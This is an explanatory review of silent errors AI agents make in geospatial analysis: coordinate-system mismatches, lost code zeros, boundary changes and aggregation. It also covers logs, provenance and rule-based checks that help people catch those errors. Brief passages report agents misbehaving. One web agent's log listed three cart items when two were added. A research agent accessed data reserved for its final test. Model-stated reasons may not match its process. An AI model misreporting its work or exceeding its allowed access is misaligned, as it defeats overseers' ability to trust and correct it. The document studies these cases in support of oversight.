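Searches for the nearest feature go wrong in the same way. The GeoPandas function for them calculates distance in the units of the coordinate system, according to its description in *sjoin.py*, in the copy of the library's source code hosted by the Linux distribution Debian. At 60° north, a hospital 0.03° east of an address is 1.7 km away, and one 0.02° north is 2.2 km away. The northern one is nearer in degrees, so the agent assigns the address to the wrong hospital. The error is not visible as an odd total, because the output is just the name of a real hospital for each address.

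Spatial databases have the same weakness. Al Nazi and colleagues list errors that can pass undetected through a chain of queries, including distances computed on a flat plane instead of over the curved earth.

### County codes and lost zeros

Layers can also match through a shared code. GeoPandas' *Merging data* calls this an attribute join, as opposed to a spatial join. Each US county has a five-digit code whose first two digits identify the state. Autauga County, Alabama, is 01001. Spreadsheet programs and pandas, the table library GeoPandas is built on, normally read a column of digits as numbers, which turns 01001 into 1001.

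If one table stores the county codes as text and the other stores them as numbers, pandas raises an error when the agent tries to join them, so the agent has to convert one column. Converting the text to numbers works, because both tables then contain 1001. Converting the numbers to text produces "1001", which doesn't match "01001". Codes without a leading zero, such as 48001 in Texas, still match. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, so it drops every county in Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado and Connecticut without raising an error.

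These seven states had 317 of the country's 3,143 counties in the 2020 census, but 64.8 million of its 331.4 million residents. Without them, the national population would come out as 266.6 million, which many readers would notice. Far fewer would notice a similar error in the national number of hospital beds or the average county poverty rate. A left join keeps every row of the first table and leaves blanks where nothing matches, but the total is still wrong because pandas skips blanks when it adds up a column. Whether the rows are dropped or left blank, a map would show a hole where California should be.

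Codes can also fail to match because boundaries have changed, and restoring the zeros doesn't fix that. In 2022 the US Census Bureau began replacing Connecticut's eight counties with nine planning regions in its data, at the state's request. The counties had codes from 09001 to 09015, and the planning regions have codes from 09110 to 09190. A county table from 2021 and a boundary file from 2023 therefore share no Connecticut codes. An inner join of the two drops the state's 3.6 million residents, and few people would notice because they are only about 1.1% of the national total.

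The agent can't solve this by matching old codes to new ones, because the planning regions cut across the old county lines. Counties and planning regions are both made up of whole towns, so the agent could rebuild figures for either from data on the state's 169 towns. It would first have to find out that the boundaries had changed, which it could do by counting the unmatched rows after the join.

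A boundary can also move while its code stays the same, as happens with some census tracts between censuses. Every row then finds a match, so counting unmatched rows doesn't detect the error. To detect it, the agent would have to compare the editions of the two files or the shapes themselves.

### What GeoPandas stops and what it lets through

GeoPandas attaches a label to each layer that names its coordinate system. Most of its protection against misalignment consists of comparing these labels.

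| What the agent does | How GeoPandas responds |
|---|---|
| Reprojects a layer that has no label | Error |
| Creates a layer with a label that contradicts the one on its shapes | Error |
| Replaces a label with a different one | Error, unless the agent adds an override |
| Joins layers by position when their labels differ | Warning, then a result |
| Joins layers by position when one has no label | Warning, then a result |
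| Measures distances in degrees | Warning, then a result |
| Joins layers by position when neither has a label | A result, with no warning |
| Buffers a layer that has no label | A result, with no warning |

In Debian's copy of the code, the join function stops the program if a join type is misspelt or a column is missing, but only issues a warning if the coordinate systems don't match. Debian's *test_array.py*, a file of tests for the library, confirms that one missing label counts as a mismatch. The warning is clear and recommends reprojecting one of the layers, but the join still goes ahead with the original coordinates. According to Real Python's tutorial *GeoPandas Basics*, the relationships between the shapes "will be computed incorrectly" as a result.

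Data without a coordinate system label gets the least protection. According to GeoPandas, geometric operations still work without one. Files from reputable publishers should include the label, but it can be lost during the analysis, for instance when code loops over the shapes one at a time. Agents often write such loops. Afterward, a buffer of 0.009 no longer produces the warning about degrees, because the software has no record that the coordinates are in degrees.

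A wrong coordinate system label can do more harm than a missing one. In GeoPandas, "to_crs" converts the coordinates, while the similarly named "set_crs" changes only the label and is meant for data that have none. By default "set_crs" won't replace an existing label, but an agent can force it to by adding "allow_override=True". When code tries to create a layer with a contradictory label, the error message suggests both functions, with "set_crs" first. An agent that follows the first suggestion gets two layers with the same label but coordinates in different systems, and comparing the labels can no longer reveal the problem.

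In the hospital example, relabelling degrees as metres puts all 8 hospitals within about a metre of one another and thousands of kilometres from the county. The overlay finds no tracts, so the total is zero. The error is harder to notice in a search for the nearest hospital, which matches every tract to a hospital unless the agent sets a maximum distance. The distances of more than 6,000 km appear in the output only if the agent specifies a distance column.

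Two layers in metres can also be misaligned. UTM, a widely used family of coordinate systems, divides the world into zones 6 degrees wide, and every zone uses the same range of coordinates. If the agent labels a layer with the neighbouring zone, the layer moves about 330 km at 60° north. With national data, the join would then match hospitals with tracts in the wrong part of the country.

GeoPandas has become stricter over time, so an agent that runs an old version has less protection. The *Changelog* dates the warning about degrees to version 0.8.0, in June 2020. Contradictory labels became an error in 2022. Later that year, the developers fixed a bug that silently overrode coordinate systems when a user appended one layer to another.

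A warning also has to reach the model to be useful. Python sends warnings and printed results through different channels, so an agent system that passes on only the printed results hides the warnings. By default, Python also shows a repeated warning from the same line of code only once. A model that does receive the warning may still continue without acting on it.

A developer can add one line of code that stops the program when two layers have different coordinate systems. AutoGIS's *Spatial join*, a lesson from a course on GIS in Python, includes this check before joining an address layer and a population grid. Their coordinate systems differ, so the program stops, and the next step reprojects the grid. Agents are good at responding to errors of this kind. But the check compares only the coordinate system labels, so it would also pass two layers with no labels, or a layer that somebody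 had relabelled without reprojecting it.

### Merging counts and rates

An agent gets no label warning about areal units. Suppose a planner wants the poverty rate of a zone made up of two districts. The first has 10,000 residents on 9 km², and 10% of them are poor. The second has 40,000 residents on 3 km², and 30% are poor. The zone then has 1,000 + 12,000 = 13,000 poor residents out of 50,000, a poverty rate of 26%.

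| How the agent combines the two rates | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights them by population | 26% |
| Takes a plain average | 20% |
| Weights them by area | 15% |
| Adds them | 40% |

All four results are possible poverty rates. Population counts, by contrast, should be added when areas merge. Geographers call quantities that add up this way extensive, and those that don't, such as rates and densities, intensive. The paper on *UrbanTrace*, a system for combining city data, points out that most standard GIS tools treat all numeric columns alike.

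Even when the arithmetic is correct, the result of an analysis can change with the boundaries the analyst uses, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. A large district may look well supplied with libraries although one corner of it has none. With small census tracts, a school may appear to have no library nearby although there is one across the street, in the next tract. Neither unit is right for every purpose, so an agent that reports a single map should at least name the unit it used.

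### How UrbanTrace combines city data

UrbanTrace is designed to give the model information that a column of numbers lacks. Before any analysis, a program profiles each dataset. It turns each column's name and a random sample of its values into an embedding, then uses this to sort the column into one of a fixed set of types, such as latitude, postcode, address or polygon. Simple rules then check the result. For example, a latitude must lie between −90 and 90, which would catch swapped coordinates in Tokyo but not in New York, where the longitude of −74 is also a valid latitude. The program also records the area covered, the dates and basic statistics, and a language model writes a description of the dataset from this profile.

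To combine datasets, the system maps each one onto a common grid. It assigns points to the cells that contain them or lie nearest, and divides polygons among cells in proportion to area. It then summarizes the values in each cell and combines the cells into the units the user wants, such as neighbourhoods. A language model recommends the method for each step, but only from a permitted list: sums for counts, weighted averages for rates and the most common value for categories. The user can see every step in a diagram, with the model's reason for it, and can override the choice.

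The developers tested finding datasets separately from combining them. For the first test, they wrote 28 planning scenarios based on real research and policy, each with three to five relevant datasets among 112 for New York City. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini attempted every scenario five times. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the relevant datasets and suggests few others. Gemini scored 0.426 with the publishers' descriptions and 0.654 with the descriptions written from the profiles, while GPT-5 mini's score rose from 0.403 to 0.651. Adding the raw profiles to these descriptions did not consistently improve the scores.

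An improvement of that size in both models is good evidence that better descriptions help. A score of 0.65 still means that a typical list leaves out relevant datasets, includes irrelevant ones, or both. The test also measures only relevance, so a model could get full marks for choosing two datasets with boundaries from different years.

The test of the combination step comes closer to measuring misalignment. The developers took 100 pairings of a dataset and a target unit from the same scenarios and scored whether each method chose the right way to map the shapes and to combine the values.

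| Method | Right mapping of shapes | Right way to combine values |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 33% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 80% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 74% | 94% |
| UrbanTrace with Claude 4.6 Opus | 87% | 100% |

The comparison favours UrbanTrace, because the other methods received only the names of the datasets and columns. They had to guess whether a layer contained points or polygons, which an agent with access to the file can look up in one line of code. The 74% therefore shows how much a model has to guess when it plans a combination without opening the data, but it is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would perform.

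The 100% score also calls for caution because a language model drafted the reference answers before people corrected them, so they may favour answers that a language model would give. The score also counts the decision to average a rate as correct, whatever weights the system uses. The paper's introduction calls for weighting poverty rates by population, but the system in its case studies weights them by area. This makes no difference for a neighbourhood inside a single district, but for one that straddles two districts it can give 15% instead of 26%, as in the example above.

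The paper's written rule for sorting columns also has a gap, because it treats any column of whole numbers with ten or fewer different values as a category. Taken literally, the rule would cover the number of libraries in each neighbourhood, and the system would merge neighbourhoods by taking the most common number instead of adding the numbers together. The language model makes the final classification and evidently avoided such mistakes in the test, but a weaker model might follow the rule.

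Most analyses need several mappings, and if 13% of mappings are wrong, four independent ones would all be right only 57% of the time. The developers attribute the remaining errors to boundaries that are hard to align, for example when a street network has to fit into zones. They accept that users will sometimes have to intervene.

UrbanTrace produced a map ranking New York neighbourhoods by their need for after-school programmes, and its developers also compared this ranking with 114 sites that the city had announced. The top half of the neighbourhoods contained 77.2% of the sites, and the top 30% contained 56.1%. This is better than chance, but the ranking includes student numbers, and a city would put after-school programmes where the students are. The result can't show that the map's layers were combined correctly without a comparison with a map of student numbers alone.

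### Agents' errors and faults in the data

These sources don't measure how often agents misalign data. UrbanTrace tests the choice of method for areal units and doesn't introduce swapped axes, lost zeros or outdated boundaries. GISAgentBench labels 2.8% of failed runs as having gaps in CRS handling, but that label may miss some skipped reprojections. Al Nazi and colleagues' agent produced runnable queries for 93.5% of Saeedan and colleagues' questions, well above the share it answered correctly, but the gap doesn't show how many wrong answers came from computing distances on a flat plane.

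It is also hard to assign responsibility for a misalignment. A publisher may have saved a county table from a spreadsheet that dropped the leading zeros, and the agent then failed to notice. Or the agent may have stripped the zeros itself while loading a correct file. The output is identical, so a benchmark that scores only the final number can't be used to distinguish the two cases. A benchmark that supplies carefully prepared data will rarely include the first.

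An experiment could separate an agent's own errors from its failures to notice mismatched sources. It would start with tasks the agent reliably solves with matching data and introduce one mismatch at a time, such as removing a coordinate label, stripping the leading zeros from a code column, or swapping in an older boundary file. Failures on the original data would be the agent's own, and the additional failures would measure how often it misses a fault in its sources. GISAgentBench, GeoBenchX and UrbanTrace's test don't make this comparison.

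An organisation with its own catalogue can remove many mismatches before an agent uses the data by storing every layer in one suitable coordinate system, keeping codes as text and recording the edition of each boundary file. An agent that downloads files from several publishers has to find the mismatches itself. A city-planning researcher at MIT, one of the four experts who tried UrbanTrace, called mismatched coordinate systems and partly overlapping areas a "big problem" in practice. She liked the diagram of steps but still wanted to verify the computations, and was most enthusiastic about seeing how the system had divided the data among the grid cells.

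## What a log of tool calls can and cannot show

People who want to verify an agent's computations, like the planning researcher who tried UrbanTrace, usually start with the tool log. A complete log lets another person repeat the analysis and get the same number, but that person may still not know whether the number is right. There is little evidence on how well people find errors by reading logs.

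### What the log has to contain

The sequence "filter, buffer, dissolve, overlay, sum" describes the correct hospital analysis and most of the faulty versions equally well. Rerunning an analysis requires the details of each step.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The request, in the user's own words | Nobody can tell whether the agent answered the question |
| Each dataset's identifier, edition and hash | A rerun loads newer data under the same name |
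| Columns and filter values | "Population" could mean the 2010 or the 2020 count |
| CRS before and after each step | A buffer in degrees looks like one in metres |
| Row counts in and out | Rows disappear unnoticed |
| Warnings | The software objects and no reader finds out |
| Software versions | A newer version treats the same call differently |
| Model version, settings and instructions | Nobody can test the same agent again |

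A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing one digit in the file changes the hash, so a matching hash confirms that a rerun uses the same data. An edition label is weaker evidence, because publishers sometimes correct a file without changing the label. Neither the hash nor the label confirms that the data suit the question.

If the agent writes its own code, the log should also include that code and any random seed (the starting value that makes random draws repeatable). Developers often leave these out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable systems that automate research, mostly in machine learning. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

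### A log with three errors

Suppose an agent reports that 18,700 people live within 1 km of a hospital, when the correct figure is about 50,200. Its log might look like this, with hashes and versions left out and "degrees" and "metres" in place of CRS codes.

| Line | Call | Rows in → out | CRS | Warning or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load hospitals, March 2026 edition | 212 loaded | Degrees | |
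| 2 | Load census tracts | 5,400 loaded | Degrees | |
| 3 | Keep hospitals in the county | 212 → 8 | Degrees | |
| 4 | Delete hospitals with any blank value | 8 → 7 | Degrees | |
| 5 | Keep tracts in the county | 5,400 → 200 | Degrees | |
| 6 | Buffer hospitals, distance 0.009 | 7 → 7 | Degrees | Result "likely incorrect" |
| 7 | Dissolve buffers | 7 → 1 | Degrees | |
| 8 | Reproject buffers and tracts | No change | Degrees → metres | |
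| 9 | Overlay, dividing POP10 by area | 200 → 35 | Metres | |
| 10 | Sum POP10 | 35 → 1 | Metres | 18,700 |

Line 4 reveals the lost row. One hospital had no telephone number in the table, so a routine clean-up command deleted it. Line 6 reveals the degree buffer through the distance, the CRS and the warning, and the reprojection on line 8 comes too late to correct the shape. Line 9 reveals the wrong column, since POP10 holds the residents of 2010, when the county had 340,000 people. Together the errors give

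7 × (π ÷ 2) × 1,700 ≈ 18,700 people.

Some of the three errors are easier to spot than others. Anyone who knows GIS would question line 6. Line 4 stands out only to a reader who asks why cleaning a table should remove a hospital. A reader can catch the error on line 9 only by knowing that a newer column exists. If the publisher had named the columns "P1" and "P2", the reader would need the documentation to see anything wrong with that line.

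Line 4 also doesn't show which hospital disappeared. A permanent identifier for each hospital would make that clear, and the Overture Maps Foundation, which publishes open map data, assigns such identifiers to its buildings, roads and places. The foundation's *How do you trust open map data in an agentic AI world?* (2026) argues that each record also needs its own metadata, including its licence, its CRS and how it was made, for example by a survey on the ground or by software that reads aerial images. Publishers usually give one licence and one note on origin for a whole dataset, so an agent that takes single records from several datasets loses that information. The foundation presents metadata for each record as a goal and reports no test of whether agents make fewer errors with it.

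### Repeating an analysis is not the same as checking it

People call an analysis reproducible when they can rerun the recorded steps, when the model would choose the same steps again, or when they have shown that the steps were right. A good log is enough only for rerunning the steps.

The saved code can be rerun on the saved data without a language model. Rerunning the code in the log above would produce 18,700 every time, so reproducing that number is no evidence against any of the log's three errors. Reproducing it does rule out some other problems, such as a number that the agent made up or copied from an earlier attempt.

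Rerunning a query may not reproduce the original answer if the data have changed. Papantoniou and Hilton (2026), in *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence*, describe an agent system that assesses risks to freight, such as a flood on a truck route or a container that gets too warm. Its answer to the same query can change after someone updates a road restriction or a hazard zone, so the system stores each approved answer with its query and the versions of the sources and the spatial index, a lookup structure that speeds up searches by location. An auditor can then recover the answer and the data behind it, but Papantoniou and Hilton don't promise that the system can regenerate the agent's reasoning.

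Their system ran for three months in a real supply chain, but they did not measure how often a repeated query gave an identical result. They report that the share of published claims without support was 25% lower than with the earlier manual process. The new system also added automatic checks and human approvals, so the improvement can't be attributed to the stored versions.

Getting the model to repeat the same steps is harder. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, favouring the likelier ones. At a temperature setting of zero, which Pothuri and colleagues used for their single runs in GISAgentBench, it picks the likeliest word each time. Even then, a hosted model's output can vary, because the way a provider's computers group requests can cause tiny rounding differences, and because providers update and retire models. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out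 in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a model may make different choices on a rerun and that the log does not capture what led to its choices.

This variation can be useful. If an organisation asks the hospital question ten times and gets about 50,000 nine times and 25,000 once, it has a reason to inspect the odd run. Replaying one log ten times would not reveal that difference. But agreement between fresh runs is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, because all ten might use POP10.

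A reviewer needs evidence from outside the log to show that the steps were right. The reviewer can look up what POP10 means in the publisher's documentation and check an official register to see whether the county has 8 hospitals, but only the planner can say whether straight-line distance was the right measure. Rasheed and colleagues similarly argue that a record of what a research agent ran does not explain why its conclusion is correct. They propose linking every important claim to the evidence for it.

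Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a format for such links in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*. In their example, an agent writes that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment recorded a smaller gain. Their format stores the claim as a separate record, linked to the exact value it is based on and to the outcome of a check. In the hospital example, the sentence in the final report would link to the sum on line 10. A program could then catch an agent that computed 18,700 and reported 81,700, but it would miss a wrong sum that the agent reported accurately. The paper illustrates the format with worked examples but does not test it experimentally.

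### From a list of calls to a provenance graph

The order of the lines in a log may not show which steps depend on which. In the hospital log, line 5 follows line 4 but does not depend on it, while line 9 combines the results of the separate hospital and tract chains. A provenance graph shows these dependencies with an arrow from each result to whatever produced it. If a publisher withdraws the tract table, someone can follow the arrows backward from the table to find every affected result.

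The main standard for such graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about what and who produced a piece of data, which people can use to judge its quality and reliability. PROV has three basic elements:

- An entity is a thing, such as the hospital layer or the final number.
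- An activity is something that happens to entities, such as a buffer operation.
- An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, which can be a person, an organisation or a program. The word is broader here than in "AI agent".

Named relations connect them. In the hospital example, the buffer operation "used" the hospital layer, the circles "were generated by" the buffer operation, and the circles "were derived from" the hospital layer. According to the documentation of prov, a Python library for the standard, users can consult such a record to find out, for example, which source files a report came from.

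PROV, a W3C standard for recording provenance, has no field for a CRS or a row count among its basic elements. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, notes that users can extend PROV's general vocabulary to geospatial analysis, but a log could follow PROV and still lack the information needed to spot a buffer measured in degrees. An early W3C draft (2012) describes PROV data as "assertions about the past", and these assertions can be false.

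Most agents save a plain list of calls, so someone has to reconstruct the graph afterwards. AgentTrails, a prototype from New York University, does this by first linking calls that match exactly, such as when one call creates a file called "circles.gpkg" and a later call names that file. It then lists weaker matches as possible links, such as a column name that appears in one call's output and a later call's arguments. Finally, a language model suggests corrections, and the program rejects any that break the graph's rules, for instance by making a step depend on a later one. The finished graph keeps exact links separate from guesses and from the model's edits.

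Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, demonstrate the prototype on a physics calculation and a gene analysis. To measure its accuracy, they marked 234 dependencies in 10 logs by hand. They call the first results promising but give no figures, and the full evaluation is still under way. GIS code may be harder to reconstruct because Python programmers often reuse one variable name for a layer through every step. Matching names would not distinguish the hospital layer before clean-up from the one after it. An agent system can avoid this by giving each intermediate layer its own identifier as it runs.

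AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs of one task, which makes unusual steps easier to see. If only one of five runs deleted rows with blank values, that step would stand out.

### What two research systems record

*TRACE* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for studying earthquakes that keeps one of the most detailed records of this kind. For each analysis, the system saves the question, the data selections, the plans it considered, the scripts it ran and their parameters, and every intermediate product. It also saves failed steps and repairs, the data behind each finding, and the alternative explanations that remain possible. The record separates information the agent had at the start from information that came in later, so a reader can check whether the agent already had the answer it was supposed to find. The record also lists the models' identifiers,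 the dates they were accessed and the randomness settings.

Saved intermediate products helped the team catch faulty data when studying a series of earthquakes off Japan. TRACE had two sources for the arrival times of seismic waves: Japan's official catalogue and an automatic reading of the raw recordings. During a quality check, people noticed many implausible arrivals in the automatic version, so the team used the official data. The problem would have been harder to trace from the final map of earthquakes alone.

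Liu and colleagues tested TRACE on 104 tasks with three language models, and 310 of the 312 runs passed. Those results are about the analyses, not the record. Five experts also reviewed two longer case studies, without scoring them. Neither evaluation measured whether a reader could use the record to find an error. Liu and colleagues say that such records "do not guarantee correctness" and that experts still have to look for unsuitable methods and missing alternatives.

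NORA, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), is closer to GIS work. It takes a research idea in spatial data science and carries out the study, from finding data to writing the report. Before each tool call, a script logs the call and blocks destructive commands. The system saves its state so that it can resume after an interruption. It also lists every dataset in a manifest, with details of each source.

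For a study of crime in Atlanta, the manifest included the retrieval date, the variables, the licence and the share of records that the spatial join had matched. The join matched 94.9% of 19,494 incidents to a census tract, which left about 1,000 unmatched. Some of these may have happened outside the area, and others may have had bad coordinates. A reader who sees the match rate can ask about the missing incidents, which would not be apparent from a finished map.

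A different NORA study shows the limits of such a manifest. The agent used old street-level photographs to measure ground-floor heights in North Wildwood, a flood-prone town in New Jersey. It took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap and did not detect that many buildings in the official property records were missing. As a result, it overlooked roughly 80 usable photographs, and the gap affected every later statistic. A manifest could correctly name OpenStreetMap as the source without showing that buildings were missing, because finding them requires a second source.

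Six specialists and three language models rated the reports from NORA's three case studies. The specialists gave an average score of 6.0 out of 10, and the models gave 7.7. Rigour was one of the criteria on which they differed most. This gap is a reason to be cautious about letting a language model decide whether an analysis is sound. The ratings cover only the finished reports, so they don't show whether the logs made errors easier to find.

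### What a log can miss or misstate

A log of tool calls can miss changes made outside the logged environment or inside a tool. An analyst may correct a hospital's position in QGIS before the agent loads the file, or a tool may alter data internally, like the loading tool that returned only the first band of a satellite image. People also intervene during a run, as in the Atlanta study, where a researcher supplied the crime data file because the agent could not download it. If a file's hash when one step saves it differs from its hash when the next step loads it, something changed the file in between, but comparing hashes can't show what happened inside a tool.

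The log can also be wrong about the steps it includes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One person asked it to order food and believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two. An agent's description of its work is therefore weaker evidence than a record of the resulting state. In GIS, the software that runs the tools should count the layer's rows and read its CRS directly, so that the log doesn't depend on the model's summary.

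The same caution applies to the reasons an agent gives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that a model's explanation may not match the process that produced its output. An agent might write that it chose POP10 because it was "the most complete column" when it took the first column whose name began with "POP". A reviewer can treat the stated reason as a lead to check. Even an inaccurate explanation can be useful if it exposes a false assumption, such as that POP10 is newer than POP20.

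More detail also creates a privacy risk. *AgentRx* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agents' failures, warns that execution records may contain sensitive data. A log that stores every intermediate table could copy patients' home addresses into a file that more people can open. Logging only row counts and hashes would reveal much less, but reviewers couldn't inspect the rows themselves.

### Can people find the errors?

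Some logs are too long for anyone to check by hand. The agents in GISAgentBench averaged between 14 and 29 calls per task, which a specialist could read in one sitting, but longer projects can involve tens of thousands of lines of code.

A log often contains evidence of an error before the run fails. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of long-running agents, 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it, as with the warning on line 6 of the hospital log. In the other 28% of failed runs, detecting the error before the failure would have required information from outside the log. These agents were not doing GIS work, so the percentages may differ for geospatial analysis.

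Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested human review in three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants worked with a web agent on three set tasks, and 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. Participants considered the agent's record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. In the second, people judged finished runs using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements.

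The third study tested a new display that lists those requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With 12 participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Readers of a GIS log can easily make the same mistake, since loading, filtering, buffering and summing is a sensible way to count people near hospitals even when the agent uses the wrong column.

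Reviewers may do better with help from another AI system. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a research paper that an agent had written. Some reviewers received only the paper and the code, while others could also question an "audit agent", a language model with access to the full record of the research. The share of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high with the audit agent. This ratio doesn't show how many errors the reviewers still missed. The comparison also can't separate the value of the log from that of the AI assistant, because the same group got both.

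An automatic auditor working alone had an F1 score of 96.5%, so it found most of the planted errors and raised few false alarms. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but the audit agents also found a real problem in one project, where the research agent had gained access to the data reserved for its final test. Queen and colleagues used the record to find the round in which this happened, then repeated the work from an earlier saved state.

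No published study appears to have tested whether people find planted errors in the log of a GIS analysis. A small pilot could use the hospital log. Analysts would receive versions with no errors, one error or all three, with or without row counts and warnings, and would mark any line they distrusted. The error-free versions are essential because an analyst who distrusts every log would otherwise get a perfect score. The analysts should also rate their confidence, since a log that makes people surer of a wrong number could do more harm than no log.

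## Checking code and results against rules

Some errors can be found without knowing the right answer, by testing a condition that every correct answer must satisfy. Programmers call such a condition an invariant. For example, the number of people living near a hospital can't be negative, so a count of minus 300 must be wrong. A program can test invariants after every run with very little computation, whereas few people will read every log.

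The choice of invariant determines which errors a check can catch. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts a list of numbers. One obvious rule is that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A faulty program that loses half the numbers can still pass this check. Catching that error takes a second rule, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input.

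### Rules for the hospital question

In the hospital example, the obvious rule is that the total must not exceed the county's population of 400,000. The degree error passes, because 25,133 is well below that limit. Even the run that buffered by 1,000 degrees passes, because its total is exactly 400,000.

A better rule checks an intermediate layer by requiring each buffer to cover about 3.14 km². The buffer in degrees covers only half that, so it fails. The table applies this rule and three others to errors from earlier sections.

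| Error | Reported total | Total is 0 to 400,000 | Each buffer covers about 3.14 km² | Counted area equals area of merged buffers | Population column adds up to 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer in degrees | 25,133 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Distance of 500 m | 12,566 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Hospital listed twice, buffers not dissolved | 56,549 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
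| Whole tracts counted | 144,000 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Residents of 2010 | 42,726 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Clinics instead of hospitals | 125,664 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The merged buffers should cover 25.1 km². The agent counts people across 28.3 km² with the duplicated hospital, and across 72 km² with whole tracts. The rule about the population column requires an official figure from outside the analysis. The clinics pass all four rules because the agent has correctly answered a different question. A rule that there must be 8 buffers would catch them, but whoever writes it must already know how many hospitals the county has.

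Each rule also needs a tolerance. A circle drawn with 64 sides covers 3.137 km², 0.2% too little, and one with 8 sides covers 2.83 km², 10% too little. A tolerance of 1% accepts the 64-sided circle and rejects the 8-sided one, which would lower the total to about 45,255 people.

The check can also repeat the agent's mistake. Web Mercator, the CRS behind most online maps, uses metres, but at 60° north one of its metres is about half a metre on the ground. A buffer of 1,000 units there covers 3.14 km² on the map but about 0.79 km² on the ground. If the check also measures the area in Web Mercator, the buffer passes and the agent reports about 12,566 people. To catch this, the check has to measure the area on the curved earth or in a CRS that preserves areas.

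### GeoContra's contracts and checks

GeoContra, the system built by Xiao and colleagues, stores such rules in a contract, a machine-checkable list of what an analysis must use, must avoid and must produce. A contract has six parts. For the hospital question, they might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Hospital question |
|---|---|
| Request | How many people live within 1 km of a hospital? |
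| Datasets, with columns, CRS and row counts | Hospitals: 212 points in degrees; tracts: 5,400 polygons in degrees |
| Expected output | One row with the column "residents", zero or more |
| Spatial constraints | Use a projected CRS for distances and areas |
| Required methods | Buffer, overlay, sum |
| Forbidden methods | Counting whole tracts |

GeoContra compares each program with its contract in three ways. The static check examines the code without running it. It flags distances, areas and buffers computed before the program handles the coordinate reference system (CRS), columns that don't exist in the data, and reversed spatial predicates, such as a search for polygons within a point. It also flags forbidden shortcuts, such as using straight-line distance in a task about walking routes.

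The runtime check runs the program and inspects its output. The output file must exist, open properly and have the required columns and number of rows. Identifiers must be unique. Counts, distances and travel times must not be negative, and ratios must lie between 0 and 1.

The task check looks for the operations that each type of task requires. For example, a program that counts features near each school must create buffers and then add up the matches for each school. In one task, Kimi-K2.5 had to find which walking paths in Somerville cross the zones around water. Its program ran and produced a file, but the task check rejected the program because it contained no spatial join or equivalent test.

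If a program breaks any rules, GeoContra sends it back to the model with a list of the violations, including the line of code and a suggested fix for each. The model writes a new version, and the checks start again. The loop ends when a version passes or the limit on rounds is reached.

In the hospital example, these checks should catch the buffer in degrees and, if the contract requires an overlay, the whole-tract count. They would probably miss a distance of 500 m, because Xiao and colleagues list no check that compares the distance with the request. A sum of POP10 would also pass, because POP10 is a real column with no negative values.

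### How many programs ran and how many passed

Xiao and colleagues tested GeoContra on 7,079 tasks in 15 areas around Boston. They built layers mainly from OpenStreetMap data and generated the tasks from templates. Counting features within a buffer makes up 42% of the tasks, finding the nearest feature 20%, and measuring access through the street network 19%. Two models, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, attempted every task once with GeoContra and once without it. Another 11 open models did the same on 300 tasks each.

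| Model | Programs that ran | Passed every check | Share of running programs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 alone | 90.9% | 47.6% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 with GeoContra | 98.2% | 77.5% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 94.7% | 57.7% | 39% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with GeoContra | 97.6% | 81.5% | 16% |
| 11 open models alone, average | 33.3% | 18.3% | 45% |
| 11 open models with GeoContra, average | 61.7% | 44.9% | 27% |

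The last column is calculated from the first two. For DeepSeek alone, 43.3% of tasks (90.9 − 47.6) ended with a program that ran but broke a rule. These were 48% of the programs that ran (43.3 ÷ 90.9), and no error message would have alerted a user to the problem.

With GeoContra, the share of all tasks that ended in a program that ran but broke a rule fell by more than half for both DeepSeek (to 20.7%) and Kimi (to 16.1%). For the 11 open models, it rose slightly, from 15.0% to 16.8%. These models still produced many more acceptable programs with GeoContra, because more of their programs ran.

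DeepSeek improved by 48.3 percentage points on buffer counts, which accounts for about 1,450 of its overall gain of about 2,120 tasks. A benchmark with fewer buffer counts could have shown a much smaller improvement.

The 120 topology tasks, which involve faulty or overlapping shapes, were the main group that did not improve. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these tasks need more specialised checks or reference solutions. Faulty shapes were the only known pitfall that clearly predicted failure in GISAgentBench, so GeoContra is weak on a problem that agents often get wrong.

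### How far to trust the gains

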